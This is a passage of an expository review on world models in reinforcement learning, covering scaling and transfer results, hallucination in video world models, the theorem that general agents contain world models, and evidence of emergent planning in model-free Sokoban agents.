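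None of this measures transfer. The models never trained on the same example twice, so their training loss is a good estimate of their loss on new examples. But these examples come from the same game, with the same kinds of player on the same maps. The average loss is

L = Σ_x p(x) L(x)

where p(x) is how often situation x occurs in the data. If a situation accounts for one token in 10,000, its loss could rise from 2 bits to 10 and add only 0.0008 bits to the average. A map outside the dataset has a weight of zero. Testing layout transfer would mean, for instance, training on six of the maps and measuring the loss on the seventh.

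Lower loss correlated with better generated video, at about 0.8. In earlier experiments, game-playing agents trained by imitation also scored higher when their loss was lower. Pearce and colleagues leave open how well their scaling laws predict performance on later tasks.

### One agent for many tasks

In the TD-MPC2 paper, Hansen and colleagues measured the effect of model size on control. They trained five models on 545 million transitions from 80 simulated tasks. The scores, out of 100, were:

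| Parameters | 1 million | 5 million | 19 million | 48 million | 317 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 16.0 | 49.5 | 57.1 | 68.0 | 70.6 |

Hansen and colleagues say that performance did not appear to have saturated. However, increasing the model from 19 to 48 million parameters added 10.9 points, while a further increase to 317 million added only 2.6. All these scores are for tasks in the training data.

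To test transfer, researchers trained a 19-million-parameter agent on 70 tasks and fine-tuned it separately on each of ten others. After 20,000 steps on a new task, it scored about twice as high as an agent that started from scratch. This shows that pretraining helped, but the experiment did not include a model-free agent with the same pretraining. The researchers expected the broad generalization they hoped for to require several orders of magnitude more tasks.

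*Learning Massively Multitask World Models for Continuous Control* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2025) increased the number of training tasks to 200, including walking, handling objects, navigation and arcade games. Its agent, Newt, extends TD-MPC2 and receives a written instruction for each task, because an arbitrary task number would give it no way to represent a new one. Newt first learns from 10 to 40 demonstrations per task and then practises all the tasks together. At the start of practice, planning worked less well than following the pretrained policy, because the value function was still inaccurate. The planner therefore favours that policy's actions at first, and this bias fades over the first 12 per cent of training. The paper reports that Newt outperformed strong baselines and adapted quickly to unseen tasks.

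Obando-Ceron, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether such results depend on planning. They compared Newt with MR.Q, which learns to predict the next latent state and the reward but uses these predictions only to shape its features. Both agents trained for 10 million steps on the 200 tasks, and the researchers then fine-tuned them on 28 others. The normalized scores on the new tasks were:

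| Steps on the new task | Newt | MR.Q |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (zero-shot) | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| 100,000 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| 200,000 | 0.55 | 0.62 |

MR.Q finished ahead on 17 of the 28 tasks. On the 200 training tasks, MR.Q learned faster, but the two agents reached similar final scores. Planning therefore doesn't seem necessary for this kind of transfer, which is consistent with Anand and colleagues' finding that a model loss helped without search. Both agents had low zero-shot scores, so most of their ability to do the new tasks came from fine-tuning.

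The comparison may put Newt at a disadvantage, because earlier work usually trained such agents for 100 million steps. The comparison also gives mixed support to the idea that prediction was the main reason for MR.Q's success. An agent with no predictive losses matched or beat Newt in all four task groups where the researchers tested it, but MR.Q beat that agent in three of them.

Training on many tasks can also make them interfere with each other. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture-of-World Models*, trained one agent on 26 Atari games. It reached 110.4 per cent of human level on average, while 26 separate agents of an earlier design reached 114.2 per cent with twice as many parameters in total. To reach this score, the single agent needed several image encoders, each for a group of similar games, and several specialized dynamics networks. A simpler shared model confused the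 games in its predictions. Sharing saved parameters, but there is no sign that learning one game made the agent better at the others.

### Learning the controls in one part of Minecraft

Most video has no record of the actions taken in it. A world model could still learn from such video if a small amount of action-labelled data were enough to learn what the actions do. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap tested this in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), which introduced Dreamer 4. This agent learns a video model of Minecraft from recorded play and trains its policy inside that model.

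In one experiment, the researchers gave the model the players' actions only for video from the Overworld, the game's ordinary landscape. They then tested how well it predicted the results of actions in the Nether and the End, two regions with different scenery that it had seen only in unlabelled video. On two measures of image accuracy, it reached 76 and 80 per cent of the score of a model trained with all the action labels.

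This is good evidence that a model can transfer its knowledge of actions to places where it has never seen them labelled. This transfer is narrower than transfer to a new world, because the model had already learned from video what the Nether and the End look like and how things move there, and because the controls do much the same thing everywhere in the game. Both measures average over the whole image, so scores probably depend more on turning the view correctly than on predicting what happens to one small block.

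### Videos of moving balls

In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can learn general physical laws from enough video. They trained video models of different sizes on up to millions of clips of simulated objects whose exact motion they knew. They then gave each model the first few frames of a new clip and measured the motion in the frames it generated. The models received no actions as input, so the tests concern only the physics.

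The researchers used three kinds of test:

- **Familiar conditions:** balls moved in a straight line, collided or fell, with sizes and speeds from the training range. Larger models and more data reduced the error until the motion was nearly correct.
- **New combinations:** each scene contained four of eight kinds of object, which gives 70 possible combinations. The models trained on up to 60 of these and faced the other ten in the test. Increasing the number of training combinations from 6 to 60 cut the share of videos that people judged physically abnormal from 67 to 10 per cent.
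- **Conditions outside the range:** the balls were larger, smaller, faster or slower than any in training. The errors were about ten times as large as in familiar conditions, and neither larger models nor more data of the same kind reliably reduced them.

Other tests suggest why. After training on red balls and blue squares, a model shown a blue ball tended to turn it into a square. It apparently continued the clip like the most similar training example, with similarity depending more on colour than on shape. Such a model can predict very well where its training examples are dense without having learned a rule that applies beyond them.

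The results agree with the theory of local dynamics. An engineer can often widen the training range, but has to know in advance which properties will vary. However, these were small models trained on artificial scenes. A model trained on a huge variety of real video might learn more general rules.

### Three kinds of hallucination

Hansen and Wang studied this question in models that do receive actions. They built a 350-million-parameter video model, closely following Dreamer 4, trained it on 200 simulated tasks, and used another ten to test transfer. The whole dataset contains 427 hours of video with recorded actions and rewards. To vary the behaviour, they included expert, random and human play, and altered some of the expert's actions by adding noise, reversing them or leaving them out.

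They call a prediction a hallucination if it looks plausible but departs from what would really happen. Each of their three types arises at a different stage, and they propose three warning signs that need no correct answer for comparison:

| Type | What goes wrong | Related warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptual | The encoder and decoder already misrepresent the current scene | A predicted latent state changes when the model decodes it and encodes it again |
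| Action-ignoring | The prediction hardly changes with the action | The predicted next state keeps shifting while the model refines it |
| Scene-diverging | The rollout contains impossible events, such as the ball in Pong jumping back into play after a goal | Predictions that start from different random noise disagree |

For a predicted latent state ẑ, the first sign is

u = ‖ẑ − Encode(Decode(ẑ))‖

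All three signs are larger in busy scenes, so Hansen and Wang divide them by the typical change between consecutive frames. On 9,000 held-out sequences from the training tasks, each sign had a rank correlation of about −0.8 with rollout quality, which they measured as improvement over repeating the last frame.

The three signs are therefore useful warnings, but part of what they detect is simply the amount of motion. When the researchers compared scene-diverging failures with sound predictions, the signs ranked the failure as more suspicious 92 to 94 per cent of the time, and the amount of motion alone did so 93 per cent of the time. The signs had a clearer advantage for action-ignoring failures, with 87 to 89 per cent against 80 per cent for motion.

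### Images from unseen tasks

The perceptual failures were severe on new tasks. Peak signal-to-noise ratio, the usual measure of reconstruction quality, fell from 38.3 decibels on ten of the training tasks to 17.3 on the ten unseen ones. That drop is equivalent to the typical pixel error rising from about 1 per cent of the brightness range to about 14 per cent.

In one example, the model was given an image of a new maze and reconstructed the agent and the goal in the right places, but drew the walls of a maze from its training data. A planner would then look for a route through the wrong maze, however well the dynamics network had learned how walls work. As with the blue ball that turned into a square, the model replaced something new with something it had seen in training.

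Tokenizers trained on far larger collections of images and video did not have this problem:

| Tokenizer | Training tasks | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Hansen and Wang's | 38.3 dB | 17.3 dB |
| The same, fine-tuned on both sets of tasks | 39.7 dB | 38.0 dB |
| Wan 2.1 | 36.5 dB | 36.6 dB |
| Cosmos | 32.8 dB | 32.7 dB |

Wan's tokenizer has 127 million parameters and Hansen and Wang's has 102 million, so size is unlikely to explain the difference. Broad training data is the more likely reason, although the designs also differ. This is the strongest evidence in the paper that broader data improves generalization. It covers only reconstruction of single images, so it doesn't show whether a dynamics model built on Wan's tokenizer would plan better in new tasks.

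### Fifty trajectories per task

Hansen and Wang then used five methods to collect 50 trajectories for each of the ten unseen tasks and for ten of the training tasks. One method used the first warning sign as a curiosity reward. The model predicted the outcomes of several courses of action, and the agent carried out the one whose predictions showed that sign most strongly. This resembles Plan2Explore's reward-free exploration, but the signal comes from the model itself instead of a separate ensemble.

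After fine-tuning on the new data, the agent planned with the cross-entropy method. On a scale from 0 to 1, random actions scored 0.118 on the unseen tasks, and the other results were:

| Data for fine-tuning | Image reconstruction | Planning score |
|---|---|---|
| None (zero-shot) | 17 dB | 0.276 |
| An agent that does nothing | 35 dB | 0.163 |
| Random actions | 36 dB | 0.228 |
| Curiosity | 36 dB | 0.325 |
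| Expert | 36 dB | 0.362 |
| Human play | 37 dB | 0.362 |
| All five together | 38 dB | 0.390 |

Curiosity reached 90 per cent of the expert's score without any expert behaviour on the new tasks. Its improvement over the zero-shot score was 57 per cent of the improvement from expert data. Each score comes from only three episodes per task, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

Data from random actions doubled the reconstruction score and greatly improved the rollouts, but surprisingly, planning was worse than with no new data (second and third rows). One reason may be that random actions rarely reach the situations that matter for the task, as in the sparse version of Cartpole.

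The planner may be another reason, because it starts its search from the actions of a policy that imitates the training data. If fine-tuning also taught this policy to act randomly or do nothing, the search would have started from worse actions even with a better model. Expert data could likewise have helped by improving the policy as well as the model. The policy may also explain part of the zero-shot score. Planning with the model did more than twice as well as random actions even though the model misrepresented the scene badly, but without a score for the imitation policy alone, it is unclear how much the world model contributed.

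### Is coverage the main cause?

Hansen and Wang conclude that hallucination is mainly a problem of data coverage. In maps of four tasks, the first warning sign was strongest where the training data were sparse, which supports their conclusion. An experiment in which they changed only how often the model trained on each task also supports it. The 20 tasks with the most video made up 26 per cent of the frames, while the 20 with the least made up 0.7 per cent.

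Training the dynamics model further with equal weight for every task improved rollouts on held-out data by 0.88 decibels and made the predictions more sensitive to actions. The same number of extra steps on the original mixture improved rollouts by only 0.42 decibels and hardly changed sensitivity to actions. Rebalancing the tasks did not improve reconstruction on the unseen tasks, however, because it can't supply images that the dataset lacks.

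Direct measures of coverage predicted failure less well than the theory might suggest. The number of frames for a task was little better than chance at identifying either action-ignoring or scene-diverging predictions. Nearest-neighbour distance, a rough measure of how unusual a case is, did better, but it predicted scene-diverging failures less accurately than the amount of motion did. These measures are crude, since a task can have a lot of video that shows the same few situations. But coverage needs a definition that doesn't depend on whether the model fails. Otherwise, any failure can count as a gap in coverage, and no result could disprove the theory. *AnyGoal* illustrates the difficulty of defining coverage, since its models failed on new kinds of contact even though each factor alone was within its familiar range.

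The larger problem is that Hansen and Wang trained a model of only one size. Their experiments show that better-chosen data helps a 350-million-parameter model, but a larger model might make better use of the same data. They acknowledge that their findings may not apply to models with billions of parameters or to real robots. The TD-MPC2 experiment did vary model size, but it tested the models on the tasks they were trained on.

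Researchers could separate the effects of model size and task coverage by training models of several sizes on 20, 60 and 200 tasks, with the same total number of frames. They could then test these models and matched model-free agents zero-shot on the same unseen tasks. If the larger models improved on the unseen tasks only when the number of training tasks also grew, the case for the coverage explanation would be much stronger.

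## Must an agent that generalizes learn a world model?

A network that is never trained to predict the next state might still have to learn what its actions do in order to act well. Model-free agents might therefore have world models too, contrary to what is assumed when they are compared with model-based agents.

### Robots that look instead of predicting

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that intelligent behaviour doesn't need an internal model. *Intelligence Without Representation* (Brooks, 1991) described mobile robots that worked unsupervised in ordinary offices. Parallel processes controlled the robots without a central system. Each process connected perception directly to action and interacted little with the others. Brooks's slogan was that the world is its own best model, because it is "always exactly up to date" (quoted on the blog A History of AI). A robot can look to see where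 a chair is, so it doesn't need a stored map that may be wrong.

In *Is there a future for AI without representation?*, Müller (2007) considered cognition without representation promising for intelligent agents, but not for conscious ones and therefore not for human-like AI.

A robot can observe only the present, so if it has to choose between two long courses of action before starting either, it can't see which would succeed. People who think flexible behaviour requires an internal model have this kind of choice in mind.

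### A theorem about competent agents

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that an agent competent at a wide enough range of goals must have learned the transition probabilities of its environment, whatever its training or architecture.

The environment must have finitely many states, at least two actions and transition probabilities that stay fixed. The agent must see the full state and be able to get from any state to any other. It receives a goal as input and chooses its actions deterministically.

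A goal is a sequence of subgoals, each of which the agent must satisfy now, at the next step or eventually. A goal can also offer a choice of sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine in several steps or find an engineer. The depth n of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence.

The agent doesn't have to be perfect. For every goal of depth n or less, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If the best policy would succeed 60 per cent of the time and δ is 0.2, the agent must succeed at least 48 per cent of the time. An observer can then compute an estimate p̂ of any transition probability p from the policy alone, with

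|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If p is 0.7 and δ is 0.2, the error is at most 0.16 at depth 21, 0.05 at depth 201 and 0.016 at depth 2,001. With δ at 0.9, the bound at depth 2,001 is still only 0.046, so even an agent that usually fails must know a lot about its environment if its goals are long enough.

However, the agent can remain ignorant of rare events. If an event has a probability of 0.01, the error bound at depth 101 is 0.014 even when δ is 0, so the agent may treat the event as impossible.

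### Recovering a probability from a policy

Suppose one cell of the grid is icy. A step north from it works with probability 0.7 and otherwise leaves the robot where it is. An observer who doesn't know this number can recover it as follows:

1. Choose a number of attempts N, for example ten.
2. For some number k, give the robot a goal with two alternatives. It can start with a step east and then, in ten attempts to go north from the icy cell, succeed at most k times. Or it can start with a step west and then succeed more than k times.
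3. Record the robot's first step, which shows which alternative it has chosen.
4. Increase k from 0 until the choice switches from west to east, and call that value k*.
5. Estimate p as (k* − ½)/N.

The robot can't influence how often the ice lets it through, so the best it can do is choose the likelier alternative:

| k | At most k successes | More than k successes | Best first step |
|---|---|---|---|
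| 5 | 15% | 85% | West |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | West |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | East |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | East |

The choice switches at k = 7, which gives an estimate of 0.65. With 100 attempts, it would switch at 70 and give 0.695. A robot with δ = 0.5 may choose any alternative at least half as likely to succeed as the better one, so it could switch at 6, 7 or 8, giving an estimate of 0.55, 0.65 or 0.75. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome recovers the whole transition function.

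Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version in a random environment with 20 states and five actions, where each action had at most five possible outcomes. Their agents learned from different amounts of random experience, with ten agents for each amount. The average errors in the recovered probabilities were:

| Steps of experience | Depth 10 | Depth 50 | Depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
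| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee for them, but the procedure worked anyway. It probably recovered nearly everything they had learned. In 10,000 steps, an agent tries each of the 100 state-action pairs about 100 times, and estimating a probability of 0.2 from 100 observations gives an average error of about 0.03.

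These agents chose their actions by planning in a learned model. The experiment therefore shows that the extraction works, but not that an agent without an explicit model would acquire the same knowledge. Letcher and colleagues' work on the Reacher arm is more relevant to that question, because they extracted their model from learned action-values.

### Agents that care only about the next step

The theorem gives no useful result for goals of depth 1, and Richens and colleagues prove that no other method could. If the robot's only goals concern where it will be after its next step, it has to know which action is most likely to get it there, but not whether that action works 70 per cent of the time or 30. Any policy that is optimal for such goals would also be optimal in an environment where all actions have the same effects, whatever the probabilities of those effects, so the policy can't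 be used to narrow them down.

The theorem is compatible with Brooks's position because it does not cover a robot that responds to its immediate surroundings and has a fixed purpose. Such a robot's success in an office is therefore not evidence against the theorem.

### How demanding are the assumptions?

The proof uses unusual goals, which restrict how many times an action succeeds. Only such goals require the robot to know p. If it just has to reach the dock, it can keep stepping north from the icy cell until it gets through, and it will arrive eventually whether p is 0.7 or 0.1. An agent could therefore be good at reaching places and still lack the knowledge that the theorem attributes to general agents.

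Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, shows that much simpler goals are enough. The two alternatives in the example above together allow all 1,024 possible sequences of ten successes and failures, but Cifuentes needs only two sequences per goal. Suppose the robot would rather try for three successes in a row than one failure, but would rather try for one failure than four successes in a row. Then p³ ≥ 1 − p ≥ p⁴, so p is between 0.68 and 0.72. With goals like these, the error shrinks in proportion to log n / n, faster than the 1/√n of the original bound.

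An agent that tosses a coin to choose between the two alternatives gets at least half the best possible chance of success without knowing anything about the ice. But Cifuentes proves that when δ is below one half, the theorem still holds for randomized policies, although with a worse error bound.

His extension to partial observation holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, provided that the goals refer to the true states. Since there is no time limit, such an agent can move at random and will keep coming back to the icy cell without knowing it. It needs to know about p only at the first step, when it chooses the likelier alternative. Cifuentes suggests defining goals in terms of what the agent observes, but the theorem can then fail, because an optimal agent needs no transition probabilities if all observations are identical. He also notes that a penalty for taking too long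 might make the theorem false.

The theorem also covers only new goals in an unchanged environment. Suppose a warning light comes on whenever the floor is wet. A robot that knows the two go together can plan for any goal in that building. If somebody then switches the light on by hand, the robot also needs to know that the light doesn't make the floor wet. Richens and colleagues combine their theorem with earlier work by Richens and Everitt to conclude that adapting to changed environments takes strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals.

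Finally, a policy can contain information that the agent never uses as a model. Suppose an engineer computes the best action for every goal and history up to some length, stores the answers in a table, and deletes the planning program. An observer could recover p from the table, but the robot only looks up answers and never predicts anything. Richens and colleagues accept this limitation and claim only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent plans with it. They raise a related objection to the good regulator theorem of 1970, which states that any good controller of a system must be a model of it. They read the theorem as showing only that the controller's policy must be deterministic, a condition met even by a controller that takes the same action in every state.

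### A model-free agent that behaves like a planner

Researchers have to examine a trained agent itself to find out whether it uses a model. Most of this work concerns Sokoban, where the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one wrong push can make a puzzle unsolvable. The theorem doesn't apply to this game because some moves are irreversible.

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained an agent called DRC with a standard model-free method. Its recurrent network has a memory laid out like the board, which it updates several times before each move. The share of held-out puzzles solved was:

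| Agent | After 20 million steps | After 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|
| DRC | 80% | 99% |
| Large residual network | 14% | 96% |
| Plain convolutional network | 25% | 92% |
| I2A, which uses rollouts from a model | 21% | 84% |
| Value iteration network, with planning built into its structure | 12% | 56% |

The comparison with I2A shows that an agent can solve thousands of unfamiliar layouts without an explicit model. It is not a controlled test of world models, because the networks also differ and I2A had scored 90 per cent in its original paper.

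Extra computation before the first move also helps DRC, whose success rate rises by 4.7 per cent when it processes the first image ten times. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reports that, in a similar agent, this benefit appeared within 70 million training steps. It then grew on hard puzzles and shrank on medium ones, perhaps because the agent learned to solve the medium ones without the extra computation.

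### Plans inside the network

A complicated set of learned habits might produce the same behaviour, so Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans in the network's activations. They trained probes, which are simple linear classifiers, to predict the direction from which the agent would next enter each square of the board and the direction in which it would next push a box off that square.

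Richens and colleagues point out that a probe may itself have learned some of the knowledge it appears to find in an agent. Bush and colleagues checked for this by training the same kind of probe on the raw board, where it performed far worse. The original probe's predictions for neighbouring squares also formed connected routes from boxes to targets, and they became more accurate when the agent had more time to compute.

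The researchers then altered these plans and found that this changed what the agent did. They built puzzles with a short route and a long one, and changed the network's activations to represent a plan in which the agent never used the short route and started along the long one. Depending on the layer changed, the agent walked the long route in 90 to 99 per cent of cases, compared with 28 to 34 per cent when the changes were random. When the agent had to push a box, it pushed it along the long route in 56 to 81 per cent of cases, compared with 4 to 32 per cent for random changes.

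Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning only if it also evaluates its plans by predicting their consequences. Their evidence that their agent does this is weaker, because it consists of examples in which the agent drafted a route, apparently found it blocked, and replaced it.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains much of the mechanism in another DRC agent. The network's memory has 96 channels, each a grid the size of the board, and 59 of them store planned movements. For instance, high activity at one square of a "right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. When the researchers erased what these 59 channels had carried over from the previous step, the success rate fell by 58 per cent. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 11 per cent, while erasing 37 randomly chosen planning channels lowered it by 41 per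 cent.

The weights that connect these channels encode how each move changes a position, which is part of a transition model. They extend routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. An obstacle produces negative activity, which spreads back along a blocked route and erases its last few steps, so another route can replace it. When Taufeeque and colleagues made these weights 1.4 times as large, an agent trained on 10-by-10 boards solved a 40-by-40 puzzle. They found similar weights in four other networks.

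DRC is well suited to learning to plan in Sokoban, because its memory has the same shape as the board and its connections, like the game's rules, are local. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a residual network and in an agent playing Minipacman, but they leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

### Two ways to acquire the same knowledge

"Model-free" therefore describes how an agent was trained, and the agent may still have learned a good deal about the dynamics. Richens and colleagues argue that their theorem removes a key motivation for model-free methods, since a general agent can't avoid learning a model. But the theorem doesn't establish how much experience model-free or model-based methods need, so it leaves open whether training an explicit model is the better way to learn the dynamics.

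An explicit model can learn from every transition, rewarded or not. It can also rule out value functions that Q-learning would accept. PLDM needed only five training mazes to learn to navigate new ones. DRC, a model-free agent, took a billion steps to master Sokoban, a game with simple rules. It can plan for only one goal, because it has no input for specifying another, such as pushing the boxes into a corner.

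On the other hand, DRC learned its partial model and its search procedure together, from the same reward. Errors in the model mattered during training only if they led to worse play, so training avoided some of the mismatch between prediction accuracy and control performance. A planner attached to a separately trained model doesn't have this advantage.

Researchers could use the extraction procedure to compare the two approaches. They could train an explicit model and a goal-conditioned model-free agent on the same experience, recover the transition probabilities from the agent's policy, and measure whether those probabilities or the explicit model's are more accurate as the amount of experience grows.
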